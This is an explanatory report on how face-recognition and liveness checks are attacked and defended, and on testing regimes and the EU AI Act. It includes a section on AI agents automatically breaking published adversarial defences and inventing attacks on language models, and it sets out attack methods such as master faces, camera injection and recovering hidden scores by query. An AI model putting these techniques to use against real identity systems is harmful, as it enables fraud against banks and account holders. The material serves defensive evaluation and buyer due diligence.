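Each addition seemed to help until testers used attacks that took it into account. The network with the addition then scored slightly below the original. The original networks might also do worse against attacks designed for them, so the additions may not be harmful, but the reported gains did not hold up. Bunzel's 2026 comparison still uses the 75.28% figure.

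RobustBench's maintainers call adaptive evaluations very useful but very time-consuming. A bank can't run one on a rented face network whose workings the supplier keeps secret, but it can ask the supplier who tried to break the defence, what they knew about it and how long they spent.

### AI systems as testers

AI systems can already do part of this work. Carlini and colleagues gave AI agents a paper on a defence and the code implementing it, then asked the agents to produce altered pictures that defeat the defence. The test included 51 implementations written by researchers and 24 that teachers had rewritten as clear exercises.

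Outsiders can check few of these defences. The researchers found 211 distinct defence papers with public code but could run the code from only 46, often because the rest depended on outdated software.

In the first version of the study, from March 2025, the best agent broke 21% of the real defences. In the conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that a group of agents together broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real defences, compared with 13% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

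Some of these defences had already been broken in published papers that might have been in the models' training data, though giving an agent the relevant paper barely improved its results. The figures also date from mid-2025, so they probably understate what current systems can do. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues had an AI agent invent attacks on language models, and these outperformed existing attacks.

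Cheaper testing gives suppliers less excuse for releasing a defence that nobody has tried to break. Attackers can use the same agents, but an outsider without the supplier's code starts with much less than the agents in these experiments had.

### Withholding scores and limiting tries

Attackers can use similarity scores to guide query attacks and to build master faces for a particular supplier. Kim and colleagues' results are good evidence for withholding these scores. On one collection of faces, the success rate of their attack on Amazon's service fell from 94% to 0.01% when they had no scores. But withholding scores also makes it harder for honest customers to choose thresholds and investigate complaints.

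Paik and Hwang suggest that suppliers could add random noise to scores instead, but they did not test this. The only evidence that noise would help is indirect, since errors in converting Amazon's scores probably weakened their attack.

An attacker could reduce the noise by repeating each query and averaging the scores. A hundred repetitions cut the noise to a tenth, but would raise the cost of comparisons in Paik and Hwang's attack from about $5 to about $500. If the supplier returns only yes or no but lets customers set the threshold, an attacker can halve the range of possible scores with each query, and ten queries locate a score to within a thousandth of the scale. Withholding scores does not protect against transfer attacks such as Huang's, which did not use them.

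Limiting the number of tries works against attackers who need many attempts. In Paik and Hwang's tests on Amazon's service at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, lowering the limit from thirty tries to ten would have prevented roughly two thirds to three quarters of the successful master-face attacks. Lowering it from thirty to five would have prevented more than four fifths.

Paik and Hwang also derive how many people a shared door can recognise safely. If the attacker's faces match each person with probability ρ, and the operator accepts a total risk ξ, the largest number of people is about

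N = ln(1 / (1 − ξ)) / ρ.

A door with face recognition can serve up to 8 people with thirty tries, or 21 with five, at a risk of 1%, given a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 and the results on Labeled Faces in the Wild. An office with 1,000 employees needs a much stricter threshold, or badges that identify people so the door compares them with only one stored face.

A strict limit on failed attempts mostly affects users whom the system already often fails to recognise. Someone with a facial injury or a poor camera may fail every time. Attackers can spread their attempts over many accounts or wait for the count to reset, so an operator also needs to count failures by device and across the whole service. Even then, a limit may not stop a thief with a good photograph of the victim, who may need only one attempt.

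### Checking that the images come from a camera

Injection attacks work because the software treats any stream of images as a camera feed. The service can look for signs of a virtual camera, a program that supplies images as if it were a physical camera. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) proposes this for remote face checks. The service can also request cryptographic proof from the phone that the app is unmodified, or require the camera or the phone's secure hardware to sign each image so that the server would detect a later replacement.

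There is little public evidence that these checks work. In the joint talk with Schuckers that Biometric Update covered, Allgrove divided injection methods into six groups. Four involve a fake or modified capture device: virtual cameras in software, virtual cameras in hardware, external video capture cards, and programs that imitate a phone. In the other two, the attacker replaces the images inside the app or on their way to the server. He said the programs that imitate a phone "mostly don't work" against injection detection, but the article gives no error rates for any group.

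These checks can exclude people with old phones, modified phones or desktop computers with external webcams. Some people also use virtual cameras innocently, for example to blur the background in video calls. A bank that refuses all these applicants needs to give them another way to apply, such as visiting a branch.

An attacker can get around a camera check by inserting the fake at a point in the image's path that the check doesn't cover, or by showing the fake on a screen to a genuine camera, which will sign that image too. Camera checks therefore also need presentation attack detection.

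### Random prompts and reflected light

A service can ask the user for something that an attacker could not have recorded in advance. Asking the user to blink or nod is a weak form of this check. The Chinese tax fraudsters prepared videos of faces doing both, and Reality Defender used a live face swap to follow Google's instructions.

Reflected light is harder to fake. In *Face Flashing* (2018), the phone's screen lights the user's face, and the software checks whether the reflections fit a face-shaped object. An attacker who holds up another screen has to hide that screen's own glare, which remained strong even under a matt film. The attacker also needs a face-shaped object that can change expression on request. Users have to hold the phone about 20 cm from their face.

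Other methods use reflections in the eyes. *Detection of Real-time DeepFakes in Video Conferencing with Active Probing* (2022) describes a method that displays a pattern on the screen and compares it with the reflection in the user's cornea. With the user 30 cm away, the reflection covers roughly 256 pixels, so glasses, poor cameras or a greater distance could easily spoil it. Schuckers described a version in which random shapes appear one after another and the reflections must match them in order. With eight shapes and a sequence of four, a recording made in advance would match by chance once in 8⁴ = 4,096 attempts.

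That calculation does not apply to software that detects each shape and draws the reflection immediately. Schuckers said the method "really raises the bar" because a deepfake would have to do this in real time, but the article on her talk gives no measured results. *A Dual-Stream Challenge-Response Protocol for Ocular Liveness Verification* (Kably, 2026) describes a test that combines a moving target for the eyes with changes in brightness that make the pupils react. In computer simulations, repeated rounds caught more deepfakes as long as the forger's software responded with some delay. Faster software would shrink that delay, and Kably says the method still needs trials with people.

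Schuckers's laboratory also examined collections of fakes that developers use to train detectors. In most of them, the swapped face did not match the person it was meant to imitate, so the fake would have failed the face comparison anyway. A detector that does well on such fakes may do worse against fakes that would pass the comparison.

Prompts can shut out genuine users who are blind, can't control their head movements or have an eye condition. Flashing light can be dangerous for people with photosensitive epilepsy, and bright sunlight can wash out its reflection for anyone.

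### Protecting templates and networks on phones

Operators can encrypt stored face templates, keep each one on its owner's device, or transform it with a secret key that they can replace after a theft. These measures make it harder to rebuild faces from a stolen database. They inconvenience users slightly, for example by making them enrol again when they replace their phone.

The protection has to stop attackers from replacing stored records as well as reading them. Encryption alone does not stop someone who can make the system accept a new record, as the administrator in ERNW's attack on Windows Hello could. Transforming a template with a secret rotation hides its numbers but keeps every similarity score the same, so it would not hinder Paik and Hwang's attack. An attacker can also ignore the database and look for the victim's photograph on social media.

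App developers can encrypt the network inside an app or run it in a protected part of the phone's hardware, so that an attacker can't copy it and calculate gradients. However, Sun and colleagues (2021) got past such protection in most of the apps they tried, and an attacker who can't copy the network may still succeed by using the free public network the developer started from. Comparing faces on a server keeps the network out of attackers' reach, but users then have to upload their face images and can't use the service offline. For phone unlocking, the loss of privacy would probably outweigh the gain in security.

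### A second factor and limits on new accounts

A second factor is something besides the face, such as a PIN, a registered phone or a physical security key. It stops an attacker who has only a matching image, whether a printed photograph, a master face or a generated video. This protection follows from the design and doesn't depend on the network, but criminals can steal the second factor too. If they know the PINs for 1% of accounts, they will attack only those accounts, so multiplying that 1% by the success rate of the face attack would make the service look safer than it is.

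Users who forget a PIN or lose a phone need another way back into their accounts, and Google offers its selfie video for this situation. A new customer has no earlier authentication factor. Reading the chip in the customer's passport partly fills that gap, because it establishes the reference portrait and shows that the customer has the document.

A bank can also limit what a new account, or an old account on a new phone, can do in its first weeks. A fraudster who spends $1 per account might expect $4 to $5 back with master faces. If a limit cuts the value of each success from $500 to $50, the expected return falls to 40 to 50 cents, and the fraudster loses money. A patient criminal can wait until the limit ends, but has to keep the account open while the bank watches it. Honest customers also have to wait, which can hurt those whose first salary or rent payment exceeds the limit.

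Searching for repeated faces among applicants helps catch people who apply under many names. The New Jersey man used his own face for at least 180 benefit claims, and this search would probably have found him despite the wigs. It would not find a criminal who generates a new face for each application, and it could wrongly link relatives or strangers who look alike.

### Human review

A human reviewer can stop attacks that exploit the difference between human and machine vision. Most people would reject a man's selfie for a woman's account, a face covered by a black grid or a portrait under coloured light. In practice, banks often discovered AI-generated customers when they looked at an application again, according to FinCEN's alert.

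Reviewers are less useful against well-made generated faces or faint pixel changes to a plausible photograph. An attacker who expects a review can choose a victim of similar age and appearance, or prepare documents that agree with each other. Reviewers can catch more attacks if they also see the device history, earlier applications and the results of a reverse image search.

Genuine cases will greatly outnumber attacks in the queue. Suppose 100 of a million applications contain altered images, and a detector has the error rates of the 2025 challenge winner. It would flag nearly all 100, along with about 34,700 honest applicants, so reviewers would find one attack in roughly 350 cases. At five minutes per case, they would need about 2,900 hours. A bank that hires too few reviewers will either keep honest customers waiting or push its staff to approve cases without looking closely.

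## Independent testing and what a certificate shows

A bank that buys a liveness check can ask the supplier how many fakes the product stops, but few banks can verify the answer themselves. They depend on government tests, which try the same fakes on many products, and on private laboratories, which suppliers hire to test one product at a time. Private laboratories often report that no fake got through, while government tests have found products that accept about half the fakes of one kind.

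### Two error rates and one threshold

A liveness check scores how likely each image or video is to be an attack, and rejects any whose score reaches a threshold T. Testers measure two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of presentation attacks that the check accepts. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users that it rejects as attacks.

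APCER(T) = attacks that score below T / all attacks

BPCER(T) = genuine users who score T or higher / all genuine users

Suppose five fakes score 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and five genuine users score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. With T at 0.65, the check accepts two fakes and rejects no users. At 0.4 it accepts one fake and rejects one user, and at 0.15 it accepts no fakes but rejects three of the five users. A check that rejected everybody would have an APCER of 0%, so a supplier who quotes only the APCER has left out the share of genuine users the check rejects.

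The right threshold depends on the use. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, give the example of automated border gates, where nearly all travellers are honest and staff must handle every false alarm. The operator might limit the BPCER to 1% and accept the resulting APCER. A bank that loses a lot of money to each fraud might limit the APCER instead.

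An average over several kinds of attack can hide a serious weakness. If testers try 900 printed photographs and 100 masks, and the check accepts 50 masks but no photographs, it has accepted only 5% of all attacks but half of the masks. An attacker who knows this will use a mask. ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing presentation attack detection, therefore defines the APCER separately for each kind of fake.

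### NIST's 2023 test of liveness software

Ngan and colleagues tested 82 prototype algorithms from 45 developers for NIST in 2023, free of charge. They ran the software on NIST's computers, using about 20,000 pictures of attacks and 21,000 of genuine users that NIST had kept private. The table gives results for impersonation with single photographs. In the middle two columns, each algorithm is allowed to reject 1% of genuine pictures.

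| Attack | Attacks accepted, best algorithm | Attacks accepted, tenth-best | Lowest BPCER if the APCER is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print or screen, with its frame and the holder's hands usually visible | 0% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Print or screen, zoomed in | 0.5% | 6% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 6% | 0.03% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 47% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 59% | 20.0% |
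| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 42% | 1.2% |

Prints and screens became harder to detect when the picture no longer showed their edges or the hands holding them. Some algorithms had probably learned to use those edges as well as signs of a fake face, and an attacker can keep the edges out of the picture by moving closer to the camera.

Success against one type of attack was a poor predictor of success against another. An algorithm from the American company ID R&D accepted none of the ordinary prints and screens but 42% of type 4 and type 7 attacks. The best algorithm against type 4, from the Taiwanese company CyberLink, accepted 13% of those attacks. To bring that down to 1%, it would have had to reject 20.7% of genuine pictures. Averaging the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms gave better results than the best single algorithm in every impersonation category, which suggests that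 the four made different mistakes.

NIST named only the attacks that several developers could already detect. This keeps developers from tuning their software to the other attacks, but it also keeps buyers from knowing which fakes the best software missed. The test also left out injection attacks, depth sensors and checks that ask the user to move, so it doesn't cover Face ID or a bank app that flashes coloured light. Developers have had three years to improve their software since the test.

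### The Homeland Security rally: matching faces

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests commercial products with volunteers at the Maryland Test Facility. Its 2025 round, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, tested face matching, document checks and liveness separately. DHS set a minimum threshold and a stricter goal for each measure, and published the results under aliases.

In the first test, each system compared a selfie with the portrait on an identity document. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that 1,632 volunteers used an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that 10 of the 16 systems met all the thresholds and 5 met all the goals. Three systems rejected more than half of the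 genuine pairs. Yevgeniy Sirotin, a researcher at the facility, said such failures might come from the configuration or from how the systems processed images. A buyer who installs a product badly could have the same problem.

The American company Paravision had the fewest false matches, 26 in nearly 8 million comparisons, or about 1 in 300,000. Comparing every volunteer's selfie on each of three phones with every other volunteer's document would give

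1,632 × 1,631 × 3 ≈ 7.99 million

comparisons, which is probably where the number comes from. Once testers have the pictures, further comparisons cost almost nothing. A liveness test needs somebody to hold up a fake each time, so its results usually rest on far fewer attempts.

The median system made about 11 times as many false matches when the two people were demographically similar as when testers paired people at random. A random pair may consist of a young man and an elderly woman, whom the network rarely confuses. Only 7 of the 16 systems had acceptable false match rates for similar pairs. The British company Shufti reported 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons, or 1 in 5,000, which is twice the 1 in 10,000 that NIST allows for verification. Shufti called this result "strong impostor resistance". Paravision was the only company to stay below NIST's limit for similar pairs while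 meeting all the other goals.

The 11-fold difference matters for the attacker described earlier, who makes thirty tries with strangers' faces. Suppose a system has a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 for random pairs and 11 in 10,000 for similar ones. An attacker who uses faces similar to the account holder's would succeed with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.0011)³⁰ ≈ 3.2%,

compared with 0.3% for random faces. In Paik and Hwang's experiments with thirty tries, master faces only about tripled the success rate. The figures come from different systems, but an attacker who knows the victim's sex, age and ethnic group may gain more by choosing suitable strangers than by computing a master face.

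### Document checks

The rally's second test measured whether systems could tell genuine identity documents from fakes. *Inside DHS's RIVR* (Singal, 2026) explains that testers use genuine and counterfeit documents and smartphone images of them. The 2025 test included documents from Maryland and California, plus fakes from a DHS investigations laboratory. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* gives the results for seven systems. Five accepted too many fakes to meet the threshold, and four rejected too many genuine documents. Only one met the threshold on every measure.

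One system rejected more than 97% of genuine documents but accepted more than 10% of the fakes, so a fake was over three times as likely as a real licence to be accepted. Another rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of the fakes.

Biometric Update's *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* reports the medians that DHS later gave for the whole field. The median document check caught 87% of more than 1,900 fakes, which represented all 50 states. A 13% miss rate would be enough for many criminals, and the document check is the only obstacle for someone who puts their own photograph on a forged licence, as the New Jersey man did.

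Genuine users had trouble with document checks too. They got through the median document check 79% of the time, the median liveness check 96% of the time and the median face comparison 99% of the time. DHS also said that about one in four genuine users failed to complete the whole procedure. Multiplying the medians gives the same result,

0.79 × 0.96 × 0.99 ≈ 0.75,

so DHS may have calculated this figure instead of observing people go through all three steps. Either way, most of the failures came from the document check, and a better face network would hardly reduce them.

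### Liveness results

Before the rally, DHS had tested both active liveness checks, which ask the user to do something, such as turn their head, and passive ones, which only examine the images. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that two active and two passive systems stopped every attack, while one system accepted 88% of prints and screens. The median acceptance rate for these attacks was 2%, but error rates varied significantly with the phone.

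The 2025 rally tested six active and twelve passive systems. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, eight of the passive systems met the BPCER threshold but only one met the APCER threshold. Their makers had apparently favoured convenience over security. Three of the active systems met the APCER threshold, and one of these accepted no attacks. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* identifies the maker of that system as Identy.io. The table gives the results of three companies that have disclosed which system was theirs.

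| Company | Type | Attacks accepted (APCER) | Genuine users rejected (BPCER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identy.io | Active | 0% | 6% |
| Idemia Public Security | Active | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Paravision | Passive | 1.7% | below 0.5% |

A system that stops every attack can still be the worse choice if it rejects too many honest applicants. If a bank received a million honest applications and 10,000 presentation attacks, Paravision's system would accept about 170 attacks at these rates. Identy.io's would accept none but would reject at least 55,000 more honest applicants. If each successful attack cost the bank $500 and each wrongly rejected applicant cost $2 in staff time, the attacks would cost $85,000 and the extra rejections $110,000, so Paravision's system would be cheaper. At $1,000 per attack, Identy.io's would be cheaper.

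These companies do better than most of the field. Paravision says that the next-best passive system accepted eight times as many attacks as its own, which would be nearly 14%. DHS reported that the median system detected only 53% of attacks with the fake that worked best against the systems it tested, so an attacker who found that fake would get past the median system on nearly half of attempts. This result isn't comparable with the earlier test's median of 2%, which was for prints and screens, so it doesn't show that liveness checks have become worse.

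Companies with good results have the most reason to identify themselves, and they choose which results to announce. Mobile ID World reports that the American company Aware announced zero successful attacks in classes A and B of the active test, but the report gives no figure for class C. Facephi, a Spanish supplier, says that in the earlier DHS test class A covered prints and still pictures on screens, class B covered paper masks and video, and class C covered sophisticated attacks that need specialised hardware and a large investment.

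Paravision also relays a finding that some active systems made more errors with older users, a difference that average error rates don't show. A bank with many elderly customers could therefore have a higher rejection rate than the published BPCER.

### The extension to deepfakes

*DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026) reports that on 21 September 2026 DHS announced a second round of testing, which will also cover deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents. Companies can apply for the deepfake test from about December, and testing will continue into 2027. The liveness test will return with fakes that DHS says it will update regularly, and the face-matching test will add selfies taken in poor light.

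DHS will ask each company that enters a deepfake detector to contribute 1,000 deepfake images that its own software detects but other detectors may miss. Testing on the pooled images should show whether a detector works only on the deepfake methods its developers know. A fake that no participant can detect would not enter the collection this way, but DHS is also asking other organisations for deepfakes, which could fill that gap.

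A test on finished images can show whether software recognises a deepfake, but not whether a bank's app would notice that the images came from a virtual camera. The published plan describes no attempts to inject images into a working product.

DHS intends to test about twice a year. It will still use aliases in the second round unless a company chooses to be named, and plans to publish company names by default from the third. Until then, a buyer can ask a supplier whether it took part and which alias it had. A refusal to answer would be informative, since suppliers with good results have been quick to share them.

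### Private laboratories and the standards they use

Suppliers often advertise that their liveness check "complies with ISO/IEC 30107-3". That standard sets out how to test and how to report the results, but it doesn't list the fakes a laboratory must try or set a maximum APCER. Two products can therefore both be tested under the standard, one against paper prints and the other against custom-made masks.

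Laboratories have added their own levels. At Level 1 of the scheme run by iBeta, an American laboratory, testers make fakes quickly from cheap, everyday materials. At Level 2 they have more time and money, and at Level 3 more still. The supplier pays for the test. Identy.io's face technology recorded 0% for both error rates at Levels 1 and 2, but its system later rejected 6% of genuine users in the DHS rally. The software or its settings may have changed in between, but volunteers in the rally also used their own hands and faces in ways that a small laboratory test might not capture. Paravision's *Making sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a world of iBeta* describes iBeta's tests as a baseline and the rally as the "gold standard" for buyers. Paravision did well in the rally, so it has an interest in that ranking, but comparing many products on the same fakes does give a buyer more information than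 a single product's pass.

A separate document, CEN/TS 18099, covers injection attacks. The European standards body CEN published it in late 2024. According to Haider's *Your liveness check passed. Was there ever a camera?*, it provides a framework for testing injection attack detection and leaves presentation attacks to the ISO standard. Passing one test is therefore no evidence about the other. Haider works for a company in the industry, but the distinction follows from the scope of the two documents.

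Injection tests can become expensive because testers have to try each kind of false image with each method of getting it into the software. Allgrove lists six injection methods, which with five kinds of image would make thirty combinations. At 150 attempts each, that is 4,500 attempts, and a supplier might want results for iPhones, Android phones and web browsers.

### FIDO certification

The FIDO Alliance sets pass marks, which the ISO standard does not. Its policy covers two certification programmes, one for biometric parts for devices that people use to log in and, since December 2023, one for face verification in remote identity checks (FIDO Alliance, 2024). A certificate for a phone's face unlock therefore doesn't apply to the selfie check in a bank's app.

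Face verification certification requires at least 10,000 test verifications and examines accuracy by skin tone, age and gender, according to Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance launches comprehensive selfie biometric IDV certification program*. A separate measure of resistance to fakes, the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), is the share of attacks in which the whole system accepts the attacker as the victim. To be accepted, a fake has to pass both the liveness check and the face comparison. A low IAPAR therefore does not prove that the liveness check is good, because the comparison can reject a poor likeness that the liveness check accepted.

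The FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements v4.1* (2025) allows an IAPAR of up to 15% at Level 1 and 7% at Level 2. A product that accepted one attack in seven could therefore hold a Level 1 certificate. Testers include deepfake videos among the fakes but show them to a real camera. The requirements also address injection attacks, though Haider notes that they do not require independent laboratory tests for them.

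The measured rates are more useful than the pass itself. In July 2024, the FIDO Alliance (2024) certified iProov's Dynamic Liveness at Level 1. The certificate lists an IAPAR of 0.00%, far below the limit, a false rejection rate of 0.14%, and a false acceptance rate of 0.021%, or about 1 in 4,800. This false acceptance rate is roughly twice NIST's limit of 1 in 10,000, but the two aren't strictly comparable because NIST's limit applies to single comparisons and a false acceptance rate applies to whole verification attempts.

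FIDO is moving closer to NIST's guidelines, which require independent evaluation of biometrics. Biometric Update reports that Schuckers, in her joint talk with Allgrove in October 2026, said version 5.0 of the certification requirements raises the number of test subjects at Level 2 and lowers the limits for both false acceptance and false rejection. The FIDO Alliance's *Face Verification Resource Documentation* lists version 4.1 as active, so a buyer should check which version a certificate refers to.

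### What no successes in 150 attempts means

Suppose a laboratory attacks a product 150 times and never gets in. How often could the attack really work? If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of 150 failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁵⁰. The highest p that would still give this result at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/150) ≈ 0.02, or 2%.

The test therefore rules out only rates above about 2% at 95% confidence. If the true rate were 2%, a criminal group that made 10,000 attempts would succeed about 200 times. When no attempt succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives the approximate 95% upper limit on the rate. A laboratory would therefore need about 3,000 attempts without a success to rule out a rate above 0.1%, and about 60,000 to support an IAPAR of "0.00%" to the last printed digit.

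One of NIST's figures has the same problem. The best algorithm it tested accepted none of 207 pictures of silicone masks, which Ngan and colleagues report as "0 ± 0". They calculated the margin by repeatedly resampling the results, which always gives a margin of zero when the results contain no errors. The formula above gives an upper limit of about 1.4% for the error rate.

Attempts in a laboratory are rarely independent either. The 150 attempts may consist of ten masks that testers held up fifteen times each. If a given mask either always works or never does, the laboratory has really made ten attempts, and the upper limit rises to

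1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%.

The truth usually lies between these extremes. A buyer needs to know how many different fakes and people the testers used, because repeating an attack adds much less information than trying a new one.

Who pays for the test also matters. A supplier who hires a laboratory can keep a failure private, adjust the product and try again. A product with a true rate of 2% has a 4.8% chance of getting through 150 independent attempts without a success. If the supplier could repeat the test ten times without really improving the product, the chance of passing at least once would be

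1 − (1 − 0.048)¹⁰ ≈ 39%.

Most suppliers presumably fix what the laboratory finds, which is a good reason to test privately. But a published pass means less if readers don't know how many tests came before it. DHS avoids this problem by publishing every system's results, though for now only under aliases.

### What a pass leaves open

A pass applies only to the fakes the testers tried, and the DHS medians show how much one effective fake can change a result.

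The product may also have changed since it was tested. A laboratory tested iProov's system in June 2024, and the certificate, which is valid until January 2028, names the product but not the software version. Suppliers can retrain a detector on their servers at any time, and they should when new kinds of fakes appear. An update that improves detection of deepfakes could make the software worse at detecting masks, and only a new test would reveal the decline. DHS's plan to test twice a year would shorten the time between tests if suppliers take part each time.

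A bank may run the system differently from the laboratory. It might choose a more lenient threshold to reject fewer applicants, or support older phones with worse cameras. Haider suggests asking which threats the laboratory tested, on which platforms and when. A bank should also ask which threshold produced the published error rates, and either use it or find out how both rates change at its own threshold.

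None of these schemes is known to test routinely against calculated changes to images. NIST excluded digital attacks, and it used the same archived pictures for all 82 algorithms, so the pictures can't have been optimised for each one. Some of NIST's undisclosed attacks could be printed adversarial patterns from published research, but those would test only whether patterns made for other algorithms also work on the ones tested. The attack classes in the DHS liveness tests are prints, screens, masks and more expensive fakes. A laboratory that follows ISO/IEC 30107-3 could include a printed pattern calculated for the product, and one that follows CEN/TS 18099 could inject an altered image, but a supplier who doesn't ask for such a test may not get one.

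Part of the difficulty is that comparative tests use the same fakes for every product, while the strongest adversarial example is usually made for one product. Testers could instead keep conditions equal by giving the same attack program the same number of queries against each product. NIST was technically in a good position to do this, since it ran the algorithms on its own computers and received a score between −1 and 1 for every picture. The closest public test so far is the 2025 challenge by Tremoço and colleagues, but its attacks weren't tailored to the detectors either, and the entries came from research teams, so the results are weak evidence about the software a bank can buy.

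## Laws and the case for and against mandatory certification

Testing face checks against adversarial examples (images calculated to fool a neural network) is mostly voluntary, but a law could make it compulsory. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some products to withstand such images, but the face recognition products it covers are mainly those that pick people out of a crowd. It does not cover phone unlocking or most bank selfie checks, which testers and criminals have fooled repeatedly.

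### What the AI Act requires

The Act sorts AI systems by risk and applies its security requirements to those it calls high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to resist unauthorised outsiders who try to exploit weaknesses to change the systems' use, outputs or performance. It names five problems specific to AI: poisoned training data, ready-made components that have been tampered with, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. The maker must, "where appropriate", take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks.

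The maker of a camera system that compares passers-by with a watchlist might train its network on attacked pictures (prevent), flag faces with suspicious patterns (detect), send flagged cases to an operator (respond), retrain the network after a successful attack (resolve) and restrict what an alert can trigger in the meantime (control). Article 15 doesn't prescribe these specific steps or set a maximum success rate for attackers.

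Annex III lists the high-risk uses. Its first entry covers biometrics and includes remote biometric identification, which the Act defines as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a database. The entry excludes verification whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is the person they claim to be. (It also covers systems that infer emotions or sort people by sensitive traits.)

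### Four products under Annex III

| Product | What it compares | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Station watchlist | Each passer-by with many wanted people | Yes, where the law permits it at all |
| Phone unlock | The person holding the phone with the owner's template | No |
| Bank selfie check | A selfie with the portrait on a document | No, if it only confirms the claimed identity |
| Image search | A picture with an index of pictures | No, but a search engine for faces probably is |

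Suppose 100,000 people a day walk past a station camera, and the system compares each of them with 1,000 wanted people at a false match rate of 1 in a million. It would make 100 million comparisons and raise about 100 false alerts a day about people who never agreed to the search. The Act therefore bans police from using live face recognition in public places, with exceptions such as looking for a kidnapped child or preventing a terrorist attack. For the remaining uses, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can lift this rule for police and border authorities.

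Phone unlocking is verification, so it falls outside Annex III. A phone therefore does not breach Article 15 if it opens for a printed photograph of its owner, as most of the phones in the Which? tests did.

A bank's selfie check is exempt for the same reason, as long as it only confirms the applicant's claimed identity. If the bank also searches earlier applications for the same face, confirming a claimed identity is no longer the system's sole purpose. The search is probably still not "remote" identification, because the applicant takes part by taking a selfie, but the wording is open to dispute.

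Ordinary image search does not appear in Annex III, but a service that finds a stranger's name from a photograph is different because it identifies people not involved in the search. It may also break a separate ban on building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), this ban has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

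A recital in the Act explains that verification is likely to have a minor effect on people's fundamental rights compared with systems that can scan many people without their involvement. The exemption is reasonable by that measure, but Article 15 would not have covered the systems that the Chinese tax fraudsters and the New Jersey man with the wigs fooled, because they were verification systems.

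### When a maker may assess itself

Before selling a high-risk system, its maker must show that it meets the law, a procedure called conformity assessment. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, makers of most systems listed in Annex III do this assessment themselves. Only the biometric systems on that list may need assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has approved to assess products.

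A maker of biometric systems that has applied harmonised standards can assess its own product or go to a notified body. European standards organisations write these standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a product that follows it meets the corresponding part of the law. The maker must go to a notified body if the standards don't exist or if it has applied only part of them. If the Commission has listed a standard with a restriction, the maker must also use a notified body for the restricted part. When standards are missing, the Commission can adopt common specifications instead.

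The standards are late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first, on quality management (Article 17), in October 2026 and are still developing the others. Article 43 ties self-assessment to standards for a different group of requirements, including Article 15, so the new standard does not help a maker of biometric systems avoid assessment by a notified body.

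The EU postponed the rules partly for this reason. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), a set of amendments to the Act, moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Legal 500 points out that the new date does not depend on the standards. Finishing the standards would reduce the outside scrutiny of face recognition. A company that wants to start selling a watchlist system in January 2028 will need an outside assessment if the standards are still missing, but it can assess itself if they are ready and it follows them.

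Systems on the market before the start date come under these rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Legal 500 reports that this test applies to each type and model, so a maker could probably leave an old model unchanged and stay outside the rules for years. That gives makers a reason not to redesign a system that has become easier to attack. Systems for public authorities must comply by a final deadline, which the original Act set at 2 August 2030.

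### The draft standard for AI security

In May 2026, the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC sent out for comment prEN 18282, the standard meant to support the security part of Article 15. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), follows the structure of the law. It has clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling both adversarial attacks and poisoning. Its testing clauses cover the choice of relevant attacks, assumptions about what the attacker knows, red-team exercises in which testers act as attackers, and the events in a product's life that call for new tests.

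The draft says it provides objective criteria for judging whether a measure is adequate. Its acceptance criteria for tests fill only part of a page and must serve every kind of high-risk AI, from exam grading to face recognition, so they can hardly set a maximum success rate for attacks with each kind of sticker or pair of glasses. The draft also states that AI security techniques are not equally mature for all systems, and it lets makers use other measures if a technique is not reasonably attainable and they justify the choice in their documentation. It does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. These caveats are warranted, given how often researchers have broken published defences, but they leave much to the judgement of the assessor, who may be the maker.

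The draft standard prEN 18282 defines an adversarial example as an input that differs slightly from a typical one. A master face is a whole new picture, so it fits that definition poorly, though it could fall under the draft's broader term "model evasion". Jake Moore's face swap at Waterloo station relied on access to the camera feed, and the draft leaves ordinary protection of networks and computers to other standards. A maker could therefore follow the draft and still sell a system whose camera feed an intruder can replace.

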